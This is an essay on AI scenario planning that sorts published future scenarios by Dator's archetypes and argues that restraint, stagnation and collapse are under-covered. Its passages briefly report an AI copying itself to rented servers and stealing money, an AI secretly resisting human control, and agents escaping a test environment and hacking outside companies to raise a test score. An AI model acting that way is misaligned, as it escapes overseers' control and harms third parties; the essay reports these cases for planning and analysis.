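This range is wider than that of any official set. It includes stagnation, one case of restraint that lasts to the end, and the beginning of what could become a collapse.

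#### Three kinds of restraint

In Multipolar World, China blockades Taiwan and threatens escalation unless the United States stops its secret AI projects. After a nuclear standoff, both countries agree to pause some military programmes, and outside auditors move into the main data centres and chip factories. The auditors struggle to distinguish ordinary use of a model from secret training, so governments eventually impose broad restrictions on commercial AI too. Markets crash, and many workers stop investing in their careers and spend more time with their families.

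Both labels for this ending are debatable. "Discipline" fits society because governments give up growth to avoid a war, though few people in the story seem to have wanted a different way of life. "Restraint" only partly fits AI capability, because much of the work continues. The Centre for Future Generations even projects in its account of its methods that AI gets better at automating AI research in this ending.

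Licensed Utopia describes restraint in more detail. The restraint comes after an AI system called Nova copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000. A treaty eventually allows licensed companies to develop AI up to a set level of capability. They pay a 25% tax and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which now also oversees AI. Member countries review the limit every year and can raise it by a supermajority.

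They do raise it in 2032, when AI is already superhuman in some respects. Transformation seems a better label than restraint because the treaty sets the pace of change without stopping it, though a reader could still choose restraint because the companies could go faster without the treaty. A company could use this ending to plan for licences and inspections, but not for a world in which AI stays at one level for ten years.

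Unstable Pause describes a world of very rapid AI progress, though its title alone would place it under restraint. The United States and China agree in 2029 to stop their companies from releasing more capable models, but both allow research to continue in private. By 2031 the leading company can run tens of thousands of AI researchers at about fifty times human speed. The American president then permits a twelve-month pilot, and China follows within days.

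The Cognitive Revolution also ends with a decision to slow down. Humanity, now rich and safe, wants to decide what kind of future is worth pursuing before going further. This decision comes after AI has taken over most of the work of government. Özcan and colleagues give it only a few sentences, so it is token coverage.

#### Where society breaks down

Hot War describes in detail how a collapse might begin. Chinese troops land in Taiwan, drones sink aircraft carriers, and automated systems order counterattacks within seconds. But the story ends before anyone knows whether the war will turn nuclear and doesn't describe the collapse itself, so a government could not use it to plan food supplies or work out which computers would still run.

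The ending of Loss of Control matches Inversion, the film archetype in which something superior takes over from humanity, better than it matches any of Dator's four. By 2196, AI has settled hundreds of star systems and the human population has fallen to 220 million, less than 3% of today's. Collapse is a poor fit because the decline comes from falling birth rates and the remaining people live in comfort and good health.

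#### Two versions of one ending

The archetype assigned to The Agent Economy depends on the version. In the PDF, agents do 40% of mental work, unemployment rises steadily, and new ways of working have replaced traditional employment. In the web version, part of the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, agents resemble digital interns who need frequent guidance, and many developed economies report only modest gains in growth. The web version would count as continued growth for society, so anyone publishing a check should say which version they sorted.

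### How a ban dropped out of the set

The Centre for Future Generations used morphological analysis and cites Norway's security planning as one of its models. It listed 25 factors, narrowed them to nine, and treated each as a yes-or-no question, which allows 2⁹ = 512 combinations. It then discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, usually by judging two or three factors at a time. For example, it ruled out combinations with an AI arms race between the United States and China but no automated AI research. Ruling out one such pair of answers removes 128 of the 512 combinations.

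One of the nine questions is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, adopt a binding agreement to restrict development of the most advanced AI "outside designated international companies or altogether". A "yes" therefore covers both a licensing system and a complete ban. The team wrote a full scenario for the licensing system but none for the ban. Two separate questions would have made the missing scenario easier to notice.

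The team also considered a strong public backlash, in which over 70% of people in the United States, Europe and China want AI development to end. It left this out of the nine questions because a backlash would mostly have its effect through other events, such as a treaty. This sensibly keeps the factors independent, but it makes it easy to miss a country whose voters ban AI without waiting for other countries. The team set aside a global recession and a disruption of Taiwan's chip supply for the same reason, so none of the nine questions is about whether society collapses.

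The team first assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict. In response to comments from outside experts, it added the longer standoff of Multipolar World, the only ending in the set in which restraint is still in force.

### Is there really no business-as-usual scenario?

*The future of AI* lists among its main findings that "there is no business-as-usual scenario". According to a press release reprinted by Journal of Cyber Policy as *‘Business-as-Usual’ AI future is Impossible, Warns New Scenario Analysis* (2025), every scenario examined involves significant transformation.

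A Bright Winter does not fit the description of a transformation very well, because a definition broad enough to include it would also include almost any useful technology. In this scenario, AI helps doctors, programmers and students, but change is slow enough for most people to adapt. Investors lose money and then cautiously return, much as they did after the dot-com crash.

The finding could instead be about likelihood, since the same passage calls non-disruptive scenarios "unlikely". But the Centre for Future Generations decided against giving its scenarios probabilities, so the set cannot show how likely a non-disruptive future is. The Centre's best argument is that existing AI could still change work and culture a great deal as more people adopt it. This is a good reason not to plan for an unchanged world, but continued growth has never meant that nothing changes. Cities grew, offices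 filled with computers and shopping moved online while basic institutions stayed the same.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the case for such a future in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades. Companies have to find uses for an invention and reorganise their work around it, and in risky fields such as medicine they also have to show that it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these steps to keep the economic effects gradual even if AI improves quickly, and they expect people to remain in control.

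Their essay belongs under continued growth for both AI and society. AI has improved enormously since 2025, but that alone can't settle how quickly organisations change. A Bright Winter has aged worse, because its agents still lose track of long tasks in 2027. Like the OECD's stalled scenario, it needs to be revised so that progress stops at a higher level.

### AI 2027 and its two endings

*AI 2027*, the best-known AI scenario of 2025, came from the AI Futures Project, a small American non-profit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. In the scenario, AI takes over the work of improving AI and becomes superintelligent within the year. The story then splits into "race" and "slowdown" endings.

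In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the team arrived at the race ending by trying to work out what would plausibly happen next, without aiming at a particular ending, and starting again many times. The team then wrote the slowdown as an alternative branch because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast about the team's later work, summarise the two outcomes as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. Superintelligence causes both, so the slowdown only delays transformation. The developers take more time over safety and then go ahead, and nobody organises society around living with less capable machines.

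The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has warned for many years that superintelligence could kill everyone. Its *Thoughts on AI 2027* praises the forecast but calls the race ending the only realistic one, and describes the slowdown as relying on "wildly optimistic miracles". This objection is about whether the slowdown would work, so it does not change the slowdown ending's archetype.

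The race ending belongs under collapse for society because Dator's definition includes extinction. It is the first scenario in any of these AI sets in which humanity is gone when the main story ends. But few planners will find it useful as a collapse scenario, because no preparation helps after extinction, although the scenario can still be a reason to act beforehand. AI also continues to flourish in it, so it doesn't cover a war or financial crash that shuts down the data centres and leaves people to cope without them.

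These sets are also less independent than their different publishers suggest. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland were among the experts who advised the Centre for Future Generations. Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, who worked on the OECD scenarios, also contributed to it. If all of these sets leave out the same family, that partly reflects the overlap in the people who worked on them.

### A planned pause in AI 2040

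In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, released a second long scenario, called Plan A, in *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* introduces Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In Bezold's terms, *AI 2027* is close to an expected future and Plan A is a visionary one.

Plan A begins in a world heading for superintelligence in 2030. The United States proposes a deal to slow down, and China accepts because it has similar fears and is losing the race. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, sets out the timetable year by year. The label depends heavily on which year one chooses:

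| Year | What happens | AI capability | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2029** | Countries declare their AI chips, admit inspectors and pause all new training. People keep using existing models. | Restraint | Continued growth |
| **2032** | Training has resumed in the open, under agreed limits. The economy grows by about 50% in a year. | Continued growth, within limits | Transformation |
| **2035** | AI matches the top human experts in every field, and further scaling stops. | Restraint, at expert level | Transformation |
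| **2040** | Regulators gradually loosen the limits, and work towards superintelligence resumes. | Transformation | Transformation |

The entry for 2035 has an unusual pair of labels, "restraint, at expert level", because the scenario fits two headings. AI is capable enough to count as transformation, but people have deliberately stopped it from advancing further. The capability labels cover both how far AI has come and whether it is still advancing, so the entry records both.

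This society is not disciplined either, because people hold back only one part of one technology while everything else changes faster than ever. Hamamoto reports that only 17% of people have jobs by 2038, and that every American adult receives a share of the fees paid for computing power and robots, about $1 million a year by 2035. Rodriguez and Cox write that the economy would roughly double every year. The pause was also never meant to be permanent, since Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan's aim as "scaling slowly and safely towards superintelligence".

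#### Why the pause ends

Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why the team did not simply extend the halt:

- **Agreements break down.** The last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.
- **Somebody may cheat.** The plan assumes that inspectors could find about 98.5% of existing chips. A country that hid the remaining 1.5% might need more than ten years to build a dangerous military AI, but not forever.
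- **Training gets cheaper.** Better chips and methods would eventually let a university-sized computer do what now takes a giant data centre, and inspectors could not watch them all.
- **Other dangers remain.** Delay leaves the world exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics for longer, and safe AI might help to prevent them.

Some of these objections resemble Bostrom's, but Alexander applies them to a period of decades, which makes them more relevant to policy. Even so, a pause from 2035 to 2040 would cover many governments' entire planning periods.

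#### The plans the team did not choose

*AI 2040* also sketches four alternatives. The table sorts them, together with the two endings of *AI 2027*:

| Scenario | AI capability | Society | What decides the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI 2027: Race** | Transformation | Collapse | Superintelligence drives humanity extinct. |
| **AI 2027: Slowdown** | Transformation | Transformation | Superintelligence leaves a few people with lasting power. |
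| **Plan B: Fight China** | Transformation | Transformation or collapse | The United States sabotages Chinese AI. By 2031 its president faces a choice between handing over to AI and moving closer to war. |
| **Plan C: Burn the Lead** | Transformation | Transformation or collapse | The leading company gives up part of its lead to work on safety. |
| **Plan D: Race** | Transformation | Transformation or collapse | Companies continue at almost full speed. |
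| **Plan S: Shut it all down** | Restraint | Continued growth, unless the halt extends beyond AI | Governments stop the most advanced development indefinitely. |

Plans B, C and D have no single label for society because the result depends on whether people keep control. Lifland estimates the chance of avoiding a takeover by hostile or misdirected AI at 72% under Plan A, 50% under Plan B, 40% under Plan C and 25% under Plan D. He says he is not at all confident in the exact figures.

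Plan S is a clear example of the missing family. The team considers it better than Plan B, but it gets less attention than the other plans. The document that compares the plans gives no estimates of how Plan S would turn out, and it includes the probability of Plan S under "Other". A planner would learn that serious people have considered a halt, but would have to work out much of the detail alone.

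Another possible omission is a scenario in which the American government takes over the AI companies, which a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement could not find, although voters might well support it. Plan B comes close, since the main laboratories merge into one project under the president. A takeover that left AI advancing would mostly be a new variant, because it would change who owns the companies without changing the basic outcome.

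### A halt with its own scenario

MIRI's researchers gave restraint a more prominent place in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, published in 2025. Of its four scenarios, two involve holding AI back:

| Scenario | AI capability | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|
| **Off Switch and Halt** | Restraint | Countries build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and then use them. |
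| **US National Project** | Transformation | The American government races to build superintelligence and keep control of it. |
| **Light-Touch** | Transformation | Companies develop advanced AI with little government interference. |
| **Threat of Sabotage** | Restraint, imposed by rivals | Countries slow down because others might attack their AI projects. |

The table leaves out society because the four scenarios are mainly about who controls AI development. The rest of the economy could keep growing under a successful halt.

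Off Switch and Halt describes a halt by treaty, which the other sets lack. It separates building the means to stop from deciding to stop, so a government could pay for chip tracking and inspectors now, before deciding whether it wants a halt. In Threat of Sabotage, AI development might slow without any agreement if every country fears an attack on its data centres, much as fear produced the truce in Multipolar World.

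The set is also of little use to people who expect an AI winter. None of the four scenarios describes AI progress stalling for technical reasons, because MIRI's researchers assume that companies will succeed unless somebody stops them.

### Whether older sets covered more

Earlier authors often wrote without a deadline. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve ways the world might look after people gain the ability to build superintelligence, or lose the chance to. Four of the twelve matter most for finding missing families:

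| Scenario | AI capability | Society | What decides the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1984** | Restraint, imposed by a ruler | Discipline | A surveillance state run by humans bans some kinds of AI research. |
| **Reversion** | Restraint | Discipline | People return to a simple way of life without advanced technology, in the style of the Amish. |
| **Gatekeeper** | Restraint, enforced by AI | Depends on the people | One superintelligent AI prevents anyone from building another and otherwise interferes very little. |
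| **Self-destruction** | Stopped by extinction | Collapse | Humanity wipes itself out before it builds superintelligence. |

The other eight range from utopias to conquest by machines and mostly fall under transformation. Tegmark covers discipline and collapse better than any recent set, though MIRI's matches his on restraint. Reversion is especially rare because people in it reject a whole way of life, not just the most dangerous models. Self-destruction also avoids the main weakness of *AI 2027* as a source of collapse scenarios, because people cause the disaster and it prevents AI from advancing.

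None of Tegmark's twelve scenarios shows AI failing to improve. He was interested in what people might do with the power to build superintelligence, so a long AI winter had little relevance to his discussion.

Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, both computer scientists, filled that gap in a 2023 blog post, *Five Worlds of AI*:

| World | AI capability | Society | What decides the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
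| **AI-Fizzle** | Stagnation | Continued growth | AI runs out of steam fairly soon, though it remains useful. |
| **Futurama** | Continued growth | Continued growth | AI changes life as much as the Industrial Revolution did, mostly for the better, and people stay in charge. |
| **AI-Dystopia** | Continued growth | Discipline, imposed by the powerful | Similar technology brings surveillance and extreme inequality. |
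| **Singularia** | Transformation | Transformation | Superintelligence solves humanity's material problems. |
| **Paperclipalypse** | Transformation | Collapse | Superintelligence destroys humanity. |

Futurama could also count as transformation for society, since few changes have been larger than the Industrial Revolution. Aaronson and Barak do not claim that their list is complete, and it has no world in which people decide to stop developing AI. A reader in 2023 would have needed both lists to find a scenario in which AI fizzles and one in which it is banned.

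The two lists are too few to show that longer horizons produce wider sets of scenarios. Neither has a fixed end date, yet only Tegmark's includes restraint. A longer horizon leaves time for more to happen, whereas a story that ends in 2030 has little time for a treaty, a war and a recovery, but the author still has to think of the missing scenarios.

### Dator's archetypes in stories about AI

In *The Workflow as Medium*, Ackerman (2025) used Dator's four futures to plan two graphic novellas about AI in cities and elections. He links well-meaning control by AI to discipline, and secret collusion between AI systems to a possible transformation. A hidden decision-making system could support growth if people have good ways to verify it, or lead to a collapse of trust if verification fails.

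Ackerman was writing stories, not sorting existing sets, but his version of discipline is worth checking for. A city AI that keeps everybody safe by overruling their choices could keep improving for years while the society under it became steadily more disciplined. Sorting only by AI capability would put that city under continued growth. In the tables above, only AI-Dystopia is labeled both growth and discipline, and there the control comes from powerful people rather than a benevolent AI.

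## Why some families are thin or absent in AI sets, and whether to add them

The four official sets contain 18 scenarios, and the sets that research groups and individual authors have published since 2023 contain another 26. The table combines the two labels for 43 of these 44. It omits Hot War, which stops before it has an outcome.

| AI capability | Society: growth | Transformation | Transformation or collapse | Collapse | Discipline | Stagnation | Not described | Total |
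|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Continued growth** | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 17 |
| **Transformation** | 3 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 18 |
| **Stagnation** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| **Restraint** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The count also leaves out Tegmark's older list and Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, which describes a single future. Some of the labels are debatable, and several of the sets shared advisers, so the totals are only a rough guide.

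AI keeps improving or reaches expert level in 35 of the 44 scenarios. Four scenarios fall under stagnation and four under restraint. In both of the definite collapses, superintelligence destroys humanity. In the three scenarios that describe society after AI stalls, the economy keeps growing. None of the 44 ends with AI stopping because society has broken down.

### What might have kept them out

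Some families may be thin or absent partly because many teams use an axis that measures only how fast AI improves. The World Economic Forum's axis runs from incremental to exponential progress, and even the lowest capability score in the 2026 British set means much better AI, so neither set could include a halt. The OECD's range starts at no progress, and its set includes a stall. But a ban and a technical failure would get the same capability score, so the OECD did not need to write separate scenarios for them.

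Sets built around other questions include more scenarios of restraint. MIRI's scenarios differ mainly in who controls AI development, and two of the four involve holding AI back. But MIRI's researchers already favoured a halt, which may explain both their choice of question and their scenarios. The choice of axes doesn't explain the lack of collapse scenarios, because the British teams had factors for safety and international cooperation, and either could have led to a collapse scenario.

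The British sets, which account for ten of the 18 official scenarios, have a rule against policy responses. Such a rule excludes scenarios of restraint before the work starts, much as shared assumptions about growth kept degrowth out of climate scenarios. But it can't be the whole explanation, because it still allows other countries to act. The OECD and the World Economic Forum also both mention government restrictions without writing a scenario in which restrictions hold AI back.

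The official sets all end in 2030, which is a better explanation for missing aftermaths than for missing treaties or crises. Take-Off leaves collapse to a short outlook beyond 2030, and Hot War stops in 2028 at a nuclear threat, just before a government would need its emergency plans. A 2030 deadline leaves little time for a treaty, but the Centre for Future Generations fits a nuclear standoff, a truce and inspections into a story that ends in 2029. A war or a banking crisis can happen within weeks, and Hines and colleagues' three-horizons study found that some topics transformed within ten years.

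Sponsors may also dislike collapse, as Dator found with his clients. None of the official sets includes a scenario that ends in collapse, which fits this explanation, but there is no direct evidence that a sponsor had one removed. The British government published Take-Off, in which AI secretly resists human control, so it was not avoiding all bad news. A simpler explanation is that sponsors who pay for scenarios about AI expect AI to be in them, and would see a bank crash that closes the data centres as a subject for another study.

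### Pairing scenarios of AI with scenarios of society

The last possible cause is that scenario writers vary the technology and leave the rest of the world much as it is. Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024), in *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, argue that nobody can understand a technology's effects that way, and use the history of the atomic bomb to show why.

The physicist Leo Szilard filed a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934. He offered it to the British government to keep it secret, but the War Office turned him down. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, less than a year before the Second World War began. The United States tested the first bomb in July 1945 and used two against Japan the next month. An arms race between two hostile blocs followed.

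Virmajoki and Laakkonen then imagine the same discoveries in the early 1930s. Many countries are in a depression, Germany is about to rearm, and Japan wants to dominate its region. The bomb might have led to short, devastating wars, or it might have frightened governments into better diplomacy. Virmajoki and Laakkonen leave both possibilities open and argue that the effects would have depended on when the bomb arrived and who had it, so a forecaster who understood only the physics could not have foreseen them.

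They therefore recommend writing one set of scenarios about AI and another about the setting in which people will use it, then "injecting" each AI scenario into each setting. Their example is software that groups research papers by topic and suggests partners in other departments. The software could speed up these partnerships and help create new fields at a university that rewards them, but few people would use it at a university organised around separate disciplines.

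The atomic example shows that the setting can matter enormously, but not how much it will matter for AI. Virmajoki and Laakkonen concede that no one can have direct evidence about a history that never happened. They also don't fully follow their own advice. One of their tables pairs gradual AI progress with small policy adjustments in the next five years, and transformative AI with fundamental social change after 15. Society again changes in step with the technology. Their method would also require scenarios in which transformative AI arrives in a society that has hardly changed, or in the middle of an economic crisis.

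The method makes gaps easier to see. Four outcomes for AI and five for society (growth, transformation, collapse, discipline and stagnation) give 20 combinations, and the scenarios in the table fill only ten. Some of the missing ten may not be worth writing, but others are easy to imagine, such as AI stagnating while society collapses, or a country falling apart while AI companies prosper behind guarded fences.

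Virmajoki and Laakkonen also apply the method to Dator's archetypes. Rapid progress in AI might be growth for the technology and collapse for the labour market, and they conclude that "Nothing is a collapse in itself". But human extinction would be a collapse from anybody's point of view.

### Restraint: would competition prevent it?

The main objection to a restraint scenario is that no company or country will slow down while its rivals continue. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to a well-known problem in game theory. The numbers below are invented scores for two AI companies, with A's score first:

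| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each company gains a point by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and score 1 each. They would have scored 3 each if both had slowed down.

Senior staff at several AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a joint statement that describes the problem in similar terms. According to The Decoder, it says that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools to coordinate don't yet exist. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei which suggests that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than a year.

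But the dilemma depends on the scores. Suppose a company caught cheating on an agreement loses 3 points, and inspectors catch half of all cheats. Racing against a rival that slows down is then worth 4 − (0.5 × 3) = 2.5 points on average, which is less than the 3 points for keeping the agreement. Companies might also value winning at only 2 points if they feared that the winner could lose control of its own AI. Each company would then prefer to slow down as long as it trusted the other to do the same.

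Companies appear to take this danger seriously. Pachocki wrote in 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). In September, OpenAI paused training because one of its models had broken out of a closed test environment. Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (Landymore, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026).

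According to Landymore, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei had earlier called for 60 days. These delays are short, but the companies accepted them without a binding agreement, which they would not do in the simplest version of the dilemma.

#### Capability limits and talks between governments

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew.

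OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

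Pachocki had suggested this measure in an article the week before. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which offers to work on shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own figures. But he notes that the measure covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. He warns that companies could game a limit based on this measure, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. A company could then obey the limit while its models became much more capable.

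Governments have agreed on less. The United States and China set up a dialogue on AI in September 2026, along with a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In their official statements, they promise to exchange views on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American name, "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is misleading.

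At that month's summit, President Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In November the two leaders agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The agreement would limit how armies use AI, but not how capable it becomes.

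MIRI's researchers call for an international halt, and other campaigners want governments to ban autonomous general-purpose AI that is smarter than people. They argue that governments already limit nuclear technology and human genetic engineering.

Amodei (2026) opposes a ban. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks companies can build AI safely, that its benefits are great, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He still wants the industry to slow down, and proposes legislation that would include speed limits on AI improving itself.

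#### Discussion of restraint is not yet restraint

In an archetype check, most of these proposals would fall under continued growth or transformation. A six-week delay hardly changes where AI will be in 2030, and OpenAI's rising limits resemble the treaty in Licensed Utopia. So the evidence from late 2026 makes slower progress more plausible than a long halt. It also shows that powerful people now discuss the mechanisms a halt would need.

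OpenAI's proposal could easily turn into a restraint scenario. Suppose the leading companies and governments adopt a limit in 2027, and AI reaches it the next year. Researchers then spend years trying to show that people can monitor a more capable system, and every attempt fails. The limit was meant to rise, but in 2032 the law still stops companies from building a better model, even though they know how.

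A tax office might expect AI to process every return by 2031 and plan to close its training college for inspectors in 2028. If its set included the restraint scenario, the office would ask whether its AI system would stay legal under a limit, and whether a court would accept a tax demand that no person had checked. It might keep the college open until the law was settled. It would also want a contract that let it use an older model if regulators withdrew the newest one.

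### Stagnation: can AI still stall?

The case for an AI plateau looks much weaker now than when the OECD stopped collecting evidence in October 2025. By February 2026, METR estimated that AI could already complete, half the time, programming tasks three times as long as those in the OECD's "Progress Stalls" scenario.

AI is also doing more of the research that improves AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that the company's model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

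It is harder to say how much this speeds up progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

These figures are a good reason to drop any scenario in which AI stalls at its 2025 level. They don't rule out a later stall, since a rising trend doesn't show where it will end. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review of forecasting methods, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) still consider another AI winter plausible. They list five conditions that could cause one: a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash and regulation. The last two could also lead to restraint, so a scenario writer should say whether anyone chose to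 stop.

A stall in investment seems the easiest of these to reconcile with the recent evidence. If the largest training run costs $5 billion and each new generation costs three times as much as the last, a single run four generations later would cost $405 billion. Investors might refuse to pay that even if they believed the model would work, because they doubted customers would pay enough for it. Cheaper chips and better methods would lower the cost, and AI might find those methods itself, so the stall need not be permanent.

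Adoption could also stall while AI keeps improving. Insurers might refuse to cover decisions that no person had checked, or a run of security failures might put off customers. This would be continued growth for AI and perhaps stagnation for society, as in the World Economic Forum's Stalled Progress. A forecast of AI capability can't rule out such a stall, because adoption depends on what people do with the models.

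A new stagnation scenario should start from what AI can already do. If progress had stopped in December 2026, people would still have had an AI that had solved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Companies could spend years finding uses for such a system, and many jobs might still disappear.

The tax office would prepare differently for stagnation than for restraint. In stagnation, its software would remain legal but the supplier might go bankrupt, so the office could pay now for the right to run the model on its own computers if that happened. It would also hire inspectors for the difficult returns that today's AI gets wrong, instead of assuming that the next version would handle them.

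#### RAND's warning about comfortable futures

Sarma and colleagues warn planners not to rely on "comfortable, seemingly probable futures". They recommend preparing for scenarios that are plausible, serious and demanding, because this often produces tools that also work in easier conditions. The advice supports adding a scenario in which AI progress stalls when a plan depends on AI improving every year, and equally one with very rapid progress when a plan assumes AI will stay much as it is.

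Their own review mostly assumes that current investment and improvement will continue at some rate. They state this assumption and acknowledge that a long stagnation would change the strategic picture considerably, but they don't develop that scenario in detail. This is a reasonable limit for a review of forecasts about when advanced AI will arrive.

Language models drafted most of the review's text. The researchers supplied the outlines and direction, checked the citations and revised the drafts. They found no sign that the models' errors had biased the analysis in one direction, but stayed alert to the possibility that different models shared blind spots. A team that uses language models to draft scenarios should do the same, because the models learn from existing writing and may repeat the kinds of future already common in it. Asking three models for ideas might then yield little more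 variety than asking one.

The review also recommends deciding in advance which events should make planners revise their assumptions, such as AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. The same method would work for a slowdown. The tax office could agree to review its plan if two years passed without a clear improvement on difficult returns, or if its supplier postponed a new model twice.

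### Collapse caused by AI, and collapse that interrupts it

Many planners would object that they learn nothing useful from a collapse scenario. If AI kills everybody, there will be no government services left to plan. If the cause is a war or a pandemic, the government already has emergency planners for it.

The first half of the objection is right about extinction, but AI could also cause a collapse that people survive. According to the July article in Axios, OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. That was far from a collapse, but a similar attack on payment systems and power stations could do much more damage, especially if the AI kept running and resisted attempts to remove it.

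The second half leaves out how different a collapse would be once people depended on AI. Suppose a war over Taiwan destroys the main chip factories and cuts undersea cables. Data centres lose their connections, and their operators can't replace broken equipment. In 2020 this would have caused a terrible shortage of computers. In 2032 it could also mean that nobody in the tax office knew how to calculate a bill. General emergency planners might miss this if they assumed offices would still work as they did in the last crisis.

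To show how governments should treat forecasts of advanced AI, Sarma and colleagues give the example of a crisis over Taiwan, which they say deserves thorough planning even if people consider it unlikely. A war over Taiwan could stop AI progress, so the same set of scenarios should include both a Taiwan crisis and advanced AI.

The two kinds of collapse can call for opposite decisions. Suppose a government has to ration electricity. If rogue AI is attacking the country, officials may want to cut power to the data centres first. If a war has damaged the grid and hospitals rely on AI to run their wards, the data centres running that AI may need power before almost anything else. An emergency plan that treats both kinds of collapse alike could lead officials to send electricity to the wrong place.

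Some preparations would help in both cases. The tax office could keep a copy of its records that it can read without AI, and make sure enough staff can collect the most important taxes by hand. Practising this once a year would cost money and produce no benefit in any future where the system keeps working. The government can't judge whether the protection is worth the cost if no scenario in its set includes an interruption.

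### Making room in a set

Adding every missing combination would produce far more scenarios than people could use. Streit and colleagues give a usual range of two to six scenarios per project, and the 2026 British set already has five. Three of those five combine continued growth in AI with continued growth in society, so some of them could change without making the set much less varied.

Slow Burn already has AI progress slowing after 2028. If investment dried up that year and progress stopped, it would become a stagnation scenario. Open Frontier already includes a conflict that disrupts the supply of chips. A more serious conflict could close data centres and leave the country short of food and power, which would make Open Frontier a scenario in which a collapse interrupts AI. The sixth scenario could be one of restraint, in which the United States and China agree on a capability limit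 and never manage to raise it. The British rule would allow this.

The drawbacks are that departments would lose some detail about a gradual slowdown, and that the Government Office for Science might reasonably consider the present versions of Slow Burn and Open Frontier more likely than the replacements. A school planning its next computer purchase would probably be better off with the existing set. But a ministry deciding whether to close a training college, scrap its paper records or sign a 15-year contract would learn more from the revised one, because those decisions would be hard to reverse if AI stopped improving, stopped working or became illegal.
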